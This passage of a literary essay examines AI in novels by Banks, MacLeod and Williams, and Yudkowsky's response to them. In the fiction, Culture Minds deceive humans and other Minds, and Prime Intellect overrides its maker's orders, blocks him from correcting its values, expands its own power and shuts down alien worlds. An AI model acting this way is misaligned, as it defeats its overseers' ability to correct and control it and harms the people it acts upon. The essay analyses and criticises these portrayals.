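When Roberts asked about the roboticist Hans Moravec, Banks said he had read Moravec's *Mind Children* a year or two after it came out in 1988 and was "quite impressed", but didn't recall it changing his mind or giving him any new ideas. The book could not have inspired the Culture, which he had been imagining since the 1970s. Debates about whether AI was possible did not interest him much. He compared them with the arguments of engineers who proved that no rocket could reach orbit because they hadn't thought of building it in stages. He hoped people might invent AIs "smarter and more decent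 than we are". He also thought humanity would have to let its AIs be themselves, which he called "another big ask".

### Minds that plot and Minds that blunder

In *Excession*, the most important characters are Minds. A black sphere that no instrument can probe appears in space, and a small informal group of Minds takes charge of the Culture's response. The Affront then steal Culture warships to seize the sphere. According to Fetlińska, Minds in the group manipulated the Affront into this. They wanted an excuse for war because they thought it a moral duty to stop the Affront's cruelty.

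Most of the Culture might have supported the plotters' aim, but the plotters never put it to a vote, and they deceived other Minds as well as humans. The rule that makes the *Grey Area* an outcast also protects conspirators, since a well-mannered Mind won't look inside another to see what it is planning.

Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, stops the stolen warships with a huge fleet of its own. In return for its help, it has demanded that a man named Genar-Hofoen come aboard and meet Dajeil, the lover he betrayed. She has lived in retreat on the ship for forty years, and the ship blames itself for letting the affair begin. Its guilt over two unhappy people is touching in a being so powerful, but it is rather alarming that the ship has brought him all that way when Dajeil doesn't want to see him. Banks answered "If we're lucky" when an interviewer asked whether gods would really be like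 these ships.

In *Look to Windward*, the Minds mean well but make a terrible mistake. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilizations, wanted to end the rigid caste system of the Chelgrians, an alien species. It secretly manipulated their politics so that a low-caste leader won high office. The lower castes gained control of the military and took revenge, and about five billion Chelgrians died before the Culture admitted what it had done.

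Jacobs wonders why the Minds failed to see this coming. If Banks wasn't being careless, Jacobs suggests, the Minds may be good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs but much worse at predicting outsiders. This would make their success at home less impressive, because they have had thousands of years to arrange the conditions there.

Banks told Roberts that the war only proves that nobody can get it right every time. The Culture uses statistics to show that its interventions do more good than harm on average, and this failure is added to the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. The defence is reasonable if the policy saves many more lives than it takes. But the Chelgrians never agreed to take part, and those who died gained nothing from the lives saved elsewhere. Banks was uneasy about such calculations. In the same year, he told the magazine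 *SFX*, in an interview republished as GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, that he did not accept that people ever have to do bad things to achieve good ones. He wished the Culture followed that principle better, and blamed its lapses on Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that does its dirty work.

The novel's most convincing example of conscience is the Mind that runs the Orbital where most of the story takes place. It lost its twin in the Idiran war some eight hundred years earlier, and is still haunted by what it did in the fighting. A bereaved Chelgrian soldier named Quilan arrives on a mission to destroy it and kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. The Mind has discovered the plan and has already decided to die at the time set for the attack, after making sure that nobody else will be hurt. It and Quilan die together. Like Riemann in *Permutation City*, it has kept its grief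 and remorse for longer than a human life. But afterwards the Culture sends an artificial assassin to kill one of the Chelgrian plotters, and the assassin tortures him to death although there are no witnesses to frighten. Jacobs finds this hard to reconcile with the Culture's apparent benevolence.

### The enemy's case

Banks began the series from the viewpoint of an enemy of the Culture. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, belongs to a nearly extinct species of shape-changers and fights for the Idirans, although their religion has no particular place for him. Banks told Roberts that he had tried hard to put the opposing view and make the Culture look like the villain at first. He admitted that his sympathies were never really in doubt and summed them up as "La Culture: c'est moi".

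On the surface, Horza objects that the Culture's people have surrendered their humanity to machines. Heath thinks his deeper complaint is that nothing in the Culture is serious. Idiran lives have a purpose, even if it is holy war, while the Culture turns everything into a joke or a hobby. The Idirans agree, and expect such a soft enemy to give up quickly. It never does, and the war causes more than 850 billion casualties.

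Horza's complaint is much easier to defend than his choice of allies. People who have handed their affairs over to machines might well have lost something important, but an empire of religious conquerors is unlikely to give it back. Even if the empire gave their lives a purpose, that purpose might not be a good one.

Heath argues that cultures used to spread mostly because they helped societies grow food, keep order and win wars. Once machines solve all such problems, he says, cultures compete only on how attractive they are, and the most contagious one wins. The Culture attracts people with pleasure, and it spreads through Contact, which helps whichever side in a foreign society shares its values. Spreading freedom to others also gives the Culture's own people a purpose, which they need because nothing they choose seems to matter much when they can do anything they like. Banks makes a similar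 point in *Consider Phlebas*, where the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the desire not to feel useless. Heath concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself". He compares it to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet, except that Banks tricks readers into taking the Culture's side.

This is a sharp reply to Banks's argument that the Minds would be bored by filling the universe with copies of themselves. If Heath is right, they are filling it with copies of their society. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a character suspects that the Culture wants machines in charge of every civilization, and remarks that fewer people want that.

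Banks wrote in his 1994 essay that Contact wants other civilizations to develop their own potential, not to become miniature Cultures, and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration because this would look too much like colonialism. His novels only partly support this, since the Chelgrian reforms aimed at an equality that the Culture itself believes in. He was more candid with Roberts, and said that at its worst the Culture resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the peasants. He thought this was still better than nothing, and pointed out that the Culture, unlike the lady, hadn't helped to make anyone poor.

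Heath is persuasive about how the Culture spreads, but his conclusion claims too much. A practice can spread because it gives people a sense of purpose and still be worth spreading, as vaccination is. A society that existed only to reproduce itself would hardly have a custom of one child per person, or let a large minority leave on the eve of a war. Commenters on his essay noted that the Borg comparison would fit almost any society that passes on its values, including the Idirans.

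### Comfort or captivity

Some readers think the Culture's own citizens are its main victims. The LessWrong post *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* deliberately reads the books against their author's intentions. Its main evidence is that the citizens are too much alike. Among trillions of people from several species, there seem to be no sociopaths and no dangerous cults, and nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology would allow it. When the Culture needs someone ruthless, it has to recruit an outsider. The post argues that the Minds must have made the citizens this way through propaganda or, more probably, genetic changes. On this reading, humans are closer to pets than to independent people, and even the secret agents are for show, because a Mind could build better ones.

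Marain, the Culture's language, is meant to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, the champion player Gurgeh spends a long time speaking the language of a brutal empire, and his drone notices that his personality has started to change. Everyone carries a terminal, which answers questions and calls for help. People have survived falling off cliffs because a terminal relayed their screams in time. Leach compares the relationship to that of parents and children, and notes that the Culture's scary stories tend to begin with someone leaving a terminal behind, much as older ones began with a child straying from the path. Banks himself wrote that the humans and drones on a starship are both something between "passengers, pets and parasites".

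The post openly ignores the needs of storytelling and treats every plot convenience as a fact about the Minds, which weakens some of its evidence. Human agents have adventures because novels about machines that send better machines would be dull, or at least hard to write. Banks was also open about the genetic changes and about Marain. He told *Wired* in 1996, as Jacobs quotes him, that people in the Culture are "just too nice" and had altered their genetic inheritance to make themselves saner. He thought real humans might need to do something similar about xenophobia. He told Roberts that Marain contains encouragements to think rationally and "even humanely".

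The disagreement is therefore mainly about who chose the change. If free people removed their own tendency to murder one another, their gentle descendants are no more captive than people whose ancestors got rid of smallpox. But if the Minds did it to make humans easier to keep, the same gentleness looks more like the result of breeding. Banks says people did it to themselves, but he never told the story of how the Culture began. Today's citizens cannot settle the matter by saying they are happy, for the same reason that Peer's contentment in *Permutation City* proves so little.

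When Roberts asked what stops the Culture from being a utopia for some at the expense of others, Banks replied that nobody could search it and find the downtrodden masses. Simple machines that cannot suffer do the dirty work. This is a good answer to a charge of exploitation, but it doesn't address the captivity reading, which is about power, because even a well-kept pet that isn't exploited is still under its owner's control. His best answer on power is in the essay, where he writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. People who dislike it can move to another civilization, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact watches to make sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals.

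In "The State of the Art", Linter, a member of the crew that visits Earth in 1977, decides to leave the Culture and stay there. He has the ship remove the glands that supply his people with drugs on demand. He argues that humans on Earth are more natural because they live as they have to, while the Culture's people live as they want to. His colleague Diziet Sma replies that an amoeba isn't more natural than a human just because it is cruder. The ship, *Arbitrary*, thinks he is making a mistake and considers whether he is mad. It can't honestly conclude that he is, so it does what he asks. The ship doesn't hold him captive, but he is free to leave only because it judges him sane.

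## Two novels that refused the machine heir: The Cassini Division and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Linter can leave Banks's Culture only because a ship judges him sane, but the heroines of two other novels from the decade act without the machines' permission. In the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), a military officer sets out to destroy a civilization of uploaded minds on Jupiter. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, a computer makes everyone immortal, and a woman about seven hundred years old eventually argues it into a breakdown.

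### The uploads on Jupiter

MacLeod's novel is set in the twenty-fourth century, after a conflict that humanity nearly lost. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Cassini Division* describes the enemy as "godlike, possibly insane former humans" who uploaded themselves and settled on Jupiter. The novel calls them the *fast folk*, or the Outwarders. According to Kara.Reviews, they copied other people's minds by force and made the copies build a wormhole.

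The 2023 review *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* recounts that viruses broadcast from Jupiter later shut down nearly every computer on Earth. The Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion people with almost no state, emerged from the chaos. Its computers are chemical or mechanical because radio can still carry viruses from Jupiter, according to HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (53)*.

The Cassini Division, the Solar Union's elite force, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. The narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, is one of its leaders and a few centuries old. The fast folk have been dormant for a long time, but now they are stirring, and she wants to wipe them out before they are ready to fight.

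### Ellen's case for killing them

Ellen believes that an upload is only a program, so destroying one kills nobody. She also believes in the "true knowledge", the Solar Union's official philosophy, which Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, sums up as self-interest and might-makes-right nihilism. It rejects words like "good" and "evil". In a discussion of the novel on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to transcend human limits through technology, one contributor explained why Ellen would distrust even peaceful Jovians. They are more capable than humans, nothing can bind them to a promise, and nobody could tell whether they were honest or waiting to turn on humanity. When someone else asked whether humanity should welcome them as its successors, J. R. Molloy answered that successors who could persuade people to welcome them would be even more dangerous.

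These two arguments are in tension. If Ellen really thinks that might makes right, she needs no excuse for destroying conscious beings, so she shouldn't care whether the Jovians are conscious.

Ellen's claim that uploads are not conscious is also almost impossible to test. A program that reproduced a brain's behaviour would remember its childhood, complain of loneliness and beg for its life whether or not it felt anything, so Ellen can dismiss whatever the Jovians say. Durham's experiments in *Permutation City* had the same weakness, since his Copy was bound to report that he noticed nothing. But this gives Ellen no evidence for her own view either, and anyone who kills because of that view ought to be nearly certain it is true.

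The novel gives her several reasons for doubt, and the fast folk do turn out to be conscious. They descend from people, and Danny Reviews' *The Cassini Division* notes that they keep some continuity with their past. Other machines in the book look and think like humans, and the story treats them as acceptable company. If programs couldn't have an inner life, those machines couldn't either. Andrew Lias, another member of the mailing list, pointed out that many characters call destroying the posthumans tantamount to genocide, and that even Ellen comes to agree.

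The argument from danger is harder to dismiss. If there is a 1% chance that the Jovians will kill everybody in the Solar Union, the expected loss is 300 million lives. Someone who compared only expected losses would destroy a million Jovians to remove that risk, even knowing that they were all conscious. But the Jovians could reason the same way. They face a force that shoots at whatever leaves their planet and is planning to exterminate them, so each side's fear gives the other a good reason to attack first.

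The Division wins. In a passage that S. J. Van Sickle copied to the mailing list, Ellen says the Division existed "to kick post-human ass. And we did." She adds that she is still proud of it.

### Whether the book is on her side

In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) told his fellow Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book" and that he wanted to learn what their worst crimes were supposed to be. He concluded that MacLeod accepts machines that look and think like humans but considers uploads that abandon the human form, speed and style of thought "an evil horror".

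The Australian writer Damien Broderick disagreed. In a message that Hanson quoted, he argued that MacLeod tries out many reactions to such beings, and that these particular uploads are explicitly a botched first attempt. Broderick guessed that the characters often reverse or modify their knee-jerk responses as they learn more. Hanson replied that a novel can have a point of view whatever its author believes or writes elsewhere.

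That is fair, but the novel is told by a soldier looking back on a war she helped to win, and MacLeod may not share her pride. Lias reported that MacLeod had publicly named only one intended moral, which was that posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before they become aggressive. Hanson wondered what finishing could mean. MacLeod's remark sounds like a joke, but it is also advice to the losing side, and an author who hated uploads would be unlikely to offer that. It also implies that the Jovians become aggressive too soon.

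Ellen is therefore right that the machines are dangerous but wrong to think they have no inner life, which makes her hard to judge. Shalizi enjoyed the book enormously but had no idea whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

In *The Cassini Division*, Ellen mocks the fast folk's hopes for the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke became far better known than the book, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". The novelist Cory Doctorow credited it to MacLeod in an essay for Locus (2007). So did the novelist Charles Stross, in an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog.

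Stross corrected himself four years later, when readers asked about the title of his new novel with Doctorow, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, in an online conversation, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012). One reader traced the phrase to Ellen. Stross answered that MacLeod says he picked it up elsewhere, but could not remember where. The Extropians had a similar joke. Red Herring (1999) reported that they called the coming changes "the technorapture", but that article appeared a year after *The Cassini Division*, so it can't show which came first. MacLeod made the phrase famous, but he probably didn't invent it.

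People now use the phrase to suggest that belief in the singularity is religion in disguise. But a prediction can resemble a religious hope and still come true. In *The Cassini Division*, the singularity does happen, and the people who go through it are conscious and able to enjoy it.

### How Prime Intellect obeys the Three Laws

Williams's computer starts out far more benign. Its maker, a scientist named Lawrence, builds Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into all his machines. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless they order it to harm someone. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Lawrence keeps his source code secret so that no army can remove the laws.

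A chip company, ChipTec, gives Lawrence processors that communicate instantly through a newly discovered loophole in physics called the Correlation Effect. He builds Prime Intellect with millions of them. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, the computer refuses to let Lawrence appear in public again. When he gives it a direct order, it says it cannot obey. The First Law has overruled the Second for the first time, which annoys him and makes him very proud. He could remove the link between live television and snipers from the computer's memory, but he leaves it alone.

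The Third Law, which Lawrence included to keep the machine in working order, does further damage by giving Prime Intellect a reason to make itself useful. Military officials want a machine that will kill, and when Lawrence refuses, ChipTec threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect within two months. The computer had been puzzling over the Correlation Effect as a low priority, but now Lawrence's job and its own existence depend on finding a practical use for the effect. It asks for the test data, works out a new physics in less than a minute, and finds that it can move matter anywhere, which gives it control over physical reality.

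It then scans a nearby hospital out of curiosity and discovers Caroline Hubert, who is 106, riddled with cancer and dying of a morphine overdose. It restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and deletes her tumours. It doesn't notice that her pain has come back along with her pulse. It needs more computing power to do more for her, so it copies its circuits into spare blocks of silicon and becomes much more intelligent. Then it reads a medical encyclopedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everybody.

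Meanwhile Lawrence tries to add safeguards. The computer accepts a rule against altering a person's body or position without permission, and another against reading people's minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a third, against using technology to change a person's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with what it is already doing under the First Law. Lawrence can rank the accepted rules only below the rule against causing death, so the computer doesn't need permission when a life is at stake, which is always the case among people who grow old.

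Lawrence could still try the circuit breakers in the basement. He knows he ought to, but he can't bring himself to destroy what he has spent his life making.

In an event called the Change, Prime Intellect moves humanity into Cyberspace, a world it runs as software. Nobody there has to die or go without anything, and Prime Intellect brings back anyone who is killed. The Second Law requires it to do almost anything people ask. Some people, called Death Jockeys, ask for painful deaths, which the novel describes in graphic detail. They sign contracts telling Prime Intellect not to intervene, even if they change their minds partway through.

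Others ask Prime Intellect to stimulate the neurons in their brains one at a time, and they tell it which ones feel good. Once they find the best combination, they never do anything else. Lawrence's ban on mind-reading doesn't prevent this, because Prime Intellect is following a physical instruction without working out what the neurons do.

The laws also stop Lawrence, who made the machine, from repairing any of this. The machine lets him inspect its mind but not change it, because a change might lead to harm. The First Law therefore overrides the Second when Lawrence wants to correct the machine's understanding of harm.

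### The alien worlds

At the time of the Change, about four hundred other worlds had life. Prime Intellect has shut them all down and keeps them in storage. Williams has Lawrence explain that aliens might one day learn to do the same to humans, which he calls "a very small risk of a very great harm". Lawrence had also defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens.

With that definition, the size of the risk makes no difference. If there is one chance in a trillion that the aliens would ever kill ten billion people, the expected loss is a hundredth of one human life. Shutting the aliens down counts as no loss at all, so even that small expected loss is enough to justify it. If one alien had counted as much as one human, the decision would have gone the other way by an enormous margin.

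Ellen reasons in much the same way about the fast folk, except that the fast folk had attacked first. The aliens had done nothing.

### Caroline's argument

Caroline has become the most famous of the Death Jockeys. After nearly six hundred years she hears about the aliens and sets out to confront Lawrence, who lives on a planet designed to keep visitors away. She builds a boat out of spaceship parts and rows and sails it for 186 days. She expects a villain who controls the machine, but Lawrence is a tired man who admits his mistake and spends his time watching its dials.

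One of these shows a ratio for any action Prime Intellect might take, with the harm from acting divided by the harm from not acting. Prime Intellect has to act if the ratio is below one. For reversing the Change, the ratio is 4.6. It was once 37, but it has been falling because Prime Intellect is no longer sure who counts as human. It used to identify humans by their bodies, until people started turning themselves into animals or giving up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks it now counts anything as human that began in a human body and keeps giving Prime Intellect things to do. Caroline points out that this is circular. She then talks to Prime Intellect, and the ratio drops as they talk.

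| What Caroline or Lawrence tells Prime Intellect | Ratio afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Caroline has not been human since the Change, because humans need something to fight or work for | 3.8 |
| Some people might become human again, but those lost in pleasure will not | 3.2 |
| The longer this lasts, the more people will ask for the same pleasure, and the machine will have to help them | 2.8 |
| In the end everybody will | 1.4 |
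| The Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks to have his own pleasure centres stimulated | 0.999 |

Prime Intellect must now undo the Change, which Lawrence says it lacks the resources to do, and it crashes.

The weak step is the claim that everybody will succumb in the end. With a constant risk of one in 100,000 a year, fewer than one person in a hundred would be lost in six centuries, but only about one in 22,000 would be left after a million years. The risk may fall over time, though, because people who have resisted for six hundred years may well not want this kind of pleasure. If the risk is one per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total never reaches two per cent. Prime Intellect also already honours contracts that tell it to ignore a person's later pleas, so people could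 protect themselves by signing one that forbade the pleasure, but neither Lawrence nor the machine thinks of that.

Caroline's deeper complaint is that a life without anything to work for isn't a human life. Williams agrees with much of this. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay he wrote after the novel, he argues that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a problem because it changes them. He had seen casino card counters so good that they could barely contain their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars changed hands. He isn't convinced that greater intelligence would cure their boredom.

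But Caroline's voyage is evidence against her. It was hard, she might have failed, and she did it inside Cyberspace. She seems to miss living with the risk of death, which she couldn't have there. Plenty of people wouldn't miss it. Lawrence says that most are glad to be rid of pain and death, and the citizens of Banks's Culture fill their centuries with hobbies. Caroline has a good case for being allowed to leave, but a much weaker one for ending the lives of all the people who wanted to stay, and she never asks them.

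### Inner life without kindness, and care without understanding

The fast folk descend directly from humans, but that doesn't make them safe. According to the contributor who explained the true knowledge, they started the war while they were still human, and boasted that humanity would soon be extinct and that they would take the planets apart, including Earth. Their hostility therefore need not have come from uploading. It is less clear what they value by the time of the novel. Ellen is wrong to think they aren't conscious, but she is still right that they are dangerous.

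Prime Intellect has no human ancestor, although Lawrence taught it much as one teaches a child. It cares about people more reliably than the fast folk ever did. Lawrence compares its laws to a sex drive and says it spends much of its time dreaming up new ways to satisfy them, so they are not orders it would rather escape. It comes surprisingly close to being a bearer of human values, if the test is whether it cares for its own reasons. But its concerns are too narrow. It wants people unharmed and their requests granted, and has only a rough idea of what harm is or whom it should protect. Williams himself thinks the laws respond to people's immediate desires and never amount to an ethical system. He especially blames Lawrence because the machine's design would have allowed him to install a proper one. He also faults Lawrence for letting the machine get out of control when he might have stopped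 it.

Whether a successor has an inner life matters most for the successor itself. If the fast folk had been empty programs, Ellen would have destroyed only dangerous machinery, and if such programs had replaced humanity, nobody would have been left to enjoy the result. People have more at stake in whether the successor understands what they value, since a computer with no feelings could have run Cyberspace as badly as Prime Intellect did.

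Unchanged people do best in *The Cassini Division*, where they survive because they are better armed. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the Change absorbs everyone, whether they like it or not. After the crash, Caroline and Lawrence wake up as teenagers on an Earth with little left of civilization but a few overgrown ruins. As far as they can tell, they are the only two people alive. Lawrence sobs that he has killed everyone else. Caroline is delighted, lights a fire with a stick, and soon wants to walk to Arkansas because it will be difficult.

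She may not have escaped. In his essay, Williams suggests that the empty Earth could be Prime Intellect's latest attempt to keep her happy, now that it has learned not to rely entirely on what people think they need. He also planned a sequel, which he says in *So what happend to the Transmigration?* would start from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace.

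## What Yudkowsky took from the novels and what he rejected

Of the readers of these novels who went on to work on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky has left the fullest record of his reading. He has described it several times since 1998, and the later accounts are less enthusiastic.

### The sentence on page 47

Yudkowsky was an optimist about technology before he read Vinge. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he names Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine, as a major childhood influence. Pournelle, a science fiction writer, used the book to argue against predictions that the world would soon run out of resources. By eleven, Yudkowsky intended to work on nanotechnology. He also grew up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, about people who hoped to escape human limits, and he dreamed of walking through the worlds of his favourite stories as an uploaded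 mind.

Yudkowsky then borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library. In the second paragraph of page 47, Vinge wrote that history would reach a kind of singularity, after which "the world will pass beyond our understanding". *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), which Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list, describes his reaction. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

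The sentence that set the course of Yudkowsky's life appeared in a science fiction book, but it came from Vinge's own commentary, not from one of his stories. It was a forecast, which Vinge argued for at length in 1993. Pournelle's and Regis's books are nonfiction too.

A later essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, dates the discovery to 1996 and describes it less dramatically. Yudkowsky says it was not a sudden revelation, because it seemed obvious in retrospect that minds smarter than humans would change the future more than any new material could. He had already decided that everybody, himself included, needed more intelligence, and Vinge showed him a better way to pursue that goal.

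Yudkowsky says his real wrong turn was deciding that a superintelligence would necessarily be supremely moral. He reasoned that his own ethics had taken a lot of thinking to build, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each gains by betraying the other.) This shows at most that morality takes some intelligence, because a clever swindler can understand the prisoner's dilemma and still cheat.

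Yudkowsky traces this mistake to his parents and mentions no novel in his account of it. When he doubted Judaism, they told him that experience mattered more than logic. He concluded that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it, so when somebody suggested that a superintelligence might not be good, he took it for denial. He had learned from science fiction to avoid a different error. He knew the stock villain who declares a new world order with himself on top, so he was careful to call himself stupid along with everyone else.

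Yudkowsky says nobody should blame science fiction for his mistake, but it may have helped the mistake persist. Pournelle warned repeatedly that anyone in space who seals a pressure suit carelessly even once will die. The warnings made little impression because in the novels this happened to minor characters. Suppose each of ten novels has a crew of six, and in each one a careless crew member dies, but never the hero. One in six travellers dies, yet a reader who always identifies with the hero has imagined coming home safely ten times. Yudkowsky blames his own selective reading, which is fair to Pournelle, but the novelists did keep sparing the hero.

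Yudkowsky's first doubts came from an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, and spoke of unbreakable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear bomb. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. He responded by finding a new reason for his old plan to build AI quickly, which was that AI should arrive before nanotechnology.

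In the message of September 1998, he was still sure that "the Powers will be ethical", but he no longer assumed that they would let people live. He thought they might take humans apart for spare atoms because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, so at nineteen or so he was prepared to accept replacement. He added that his commitment to the singularity would hardly change if the odds of such outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. He said this let him weigh the arguments calmly, which has some value, since people judge badly when they can't bear one of the answers. But someone who would act the same way anywhere in that range has little reason to work out the actual odds.

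He was using Vinge's word, but the Powers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* are not reliably ethical at all.

### The exchange with Hal Finney

Five days later, Yudkowsky discussed Vinge's fiction with Hal Finney on the Extropians mailing list. Finney had first encountered the idea of the singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*, and he noticed that AI didn't seem to have caused it in that novel. In his interpretation, people on Earth were using a technology like telepathy to join into one enormous mind.

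Yudkowsky agreed. He said that the first story in the *True Names* collection is about raising intelligence and the title story is about linking brains to computers. He said *A Fire Upon the Deep* is the only one of Vinge's works with Powers that are purely AI.

Yudkowsky did not expect the singularity to come through better brains. Enhancement is slow, because the technology has to improve people before they can improve the technology. He had written guides to enhancement by brain surgery, and the methods took years and worked properly only if they began in infancy. An AI that rewrites itself skips the step of improving people. If each round of human enhancement has to wait twenty years for children to grow up, five rounds take a century, while a program that needs a month per round finishes five in five months. Yudkowsky was already separating what Vinge needed for a plot from what was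 likely to happen. He thought the slow version was great for stories because novelists can follow characters through it, whereas an author writing about the fast version needs "a great big Zone" to keep the Power at a distance.

Yudkowsky later became known for *Friendly AI*, his name for a superintelligence built to be reliably good for people. One LessWrong commenter has wondered whether he would have come up with the idea several years earlier if he had first read about the singularity in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the Blight threatens a whole galaxy, instead of in *True Names*.

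The exchange with Finney counts against this. In September 1998 Yudkowsky knew the novel well enough to compare it with Vinge's other work, and in the same week he was telling people that the Powers would be ethical. The commenter could reply that first impressions matter most, and that *True Names* had already made Yudkowsky an enthusiast by the time he read about the Blight. That is possible, but it can't be tested. Someone who believes that intelligence brings morality can easily treat the Blight as an exception, because an ancient enemy designed it. And if Yudkowsky held that belief because of arguments with his parents, reading Vinge's books in a different order would probably not have changed his mind.

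In September 2000 Yudkowsky began a small paper on Friendly AI. By April 2001, when he announced it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to. He later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even then he didn't say "Stop", because he hadn't grasped at a gut level that nature was allowed to kill him.

### A reading list for Friendly AI

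*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has an appendix of fiction with relevant plot elements. *A Fire Upon the Deep* is listed first, and Yudkowsky especially recommends its opening seven pages, where the researchers wake the Blight. He had known the novel for at least two and a half years by then. Once he had his theory, he could use those pages to show other people what he was worried about, though the theory hadn't come from the novel.

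He was harder on Asimov. He wrote that controlling an AI with the Three Laws would be like building a starship with the warp drive from *Star Trek*. The laws restrain a machine that might want to break them, but he wanted to build one that had no such wish. As he put it, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His example was Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but didn't want to, because it would have hurt people. A Friendly AI in this sense is very close to a bearer of human values.

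Egan's influence on him is harder to determine. The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, which is about Egan's later mockery of Yudkowsky's circle, quotes Yudkowsky calling *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written" and saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". According to one LessWrong commenter, however, the second remark was about a single quotation from *Diaspora*, which Yudkowsky had picked as an example of something that shouldn't happen. If so, the book changed his thinking by serving as a warning.

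*Diaspora* affected Yudkowsky a great deal, but his note on it in the appendix is lukewarm. He calls it chiefly useful for getting over future shock, the distress of too much change, and adds, "No transhumans appear." Egan's citizens have lived as software for centuries, but Yudkowsky considers them no smarter than people. His one indisputable borrowing is a small one, the pronoun "ve" from Egan's novel *Distress*, which he uses for an AI and apologized for twice. He uses it because "it" could mean anything mentioned in the last paragraph, and "he" or "she" would make the machine seem human.

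Yudkowsky also rejected uploads as the best route to superintelligence, whereas Vinge hoped that humans would become their own successors. Even if people had a working uploading machine, he wrote, they ought to prefer that a Friendly AI go first. He wanted to test the AI in "wisdom tournaments", where it would have to make the right moral decisions with half its brain shut down, with false information and with deliberate errors in its code. In the terms used for the novels, he cared about a successor's values and hardly at all about its descent. His comparison is a little unfair to the uploads, though, because he takes human beings as they are but assumes the AI will be as good as he specifies.

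### A reply to Egan about table legs

Yudkowsky's longest answer to the novels is *fun theory*, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what would make a very long life worth living if technology set few limits. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he calls the series "my reply to Greg Egan", who was his favourite science fiction author. He wrote it partly for people who reject such a future, or life itself, because they can't imagine being happy in it.

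Yudkowsky is horrified by a passage in *Permutation City* in which Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Peer had earlier spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, then written over three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, and then discovered new mathematical results in group theory. Yudkowsky could see himself carving one table leg if it had something to teach him. But Peer learned nothing from his last one that the others hadn't taught him, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". Peer enjoys the work only because he has been altered to enjoy it, and he could just as well have been altered to enjoy noughts and crosses.

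Yudkowsky also argues that nobody need be reduced to this, because a mind that keeps growing can take on new problems as the old ones become trivial. Fun lies between problems that are too easy to teach anything and problems that are too hard to attempt. A beginner learns some deep ideas from a Rubik's Cube, for example that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else alone. A second scrambled cube is still fun but has less to teach, and a bigger cube doesn't bring back the first surprise. Smarter minds use up this kind of fun faster, but they can also enjoy problems that were once beyond them, as humans enjoy a cube that means nothing to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky expects people who keep getting smarter to leave most of each level unexplored.

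Whether a growing mind runs out of problems depends on how fast it solves them. Suppose a mind of size N can enjoy N² problems, which Yudkowsky offers as a ridiculously low rate of growth. Growing from size 100 to size 101 then adds 201 problems, so a mind that solves a hundred problems at each size will never run out. But larger minds also tend to be quicker. A mind that solves three problems for every unit of its size would solve 300 at size 100 and gain only 201 by growing. To avoid running out, it would have to grow before it had solved all 300.

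Yudkowsky cites the busy beaver numbers as evidence that the supply of insights has no end. The Nth number is the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with N states can take, starting with a blank memory, before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can calculate them all, so there is always some new behaviour that the old rules don't cover. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and concedes that a reader might not find an eternity of it very exciting.

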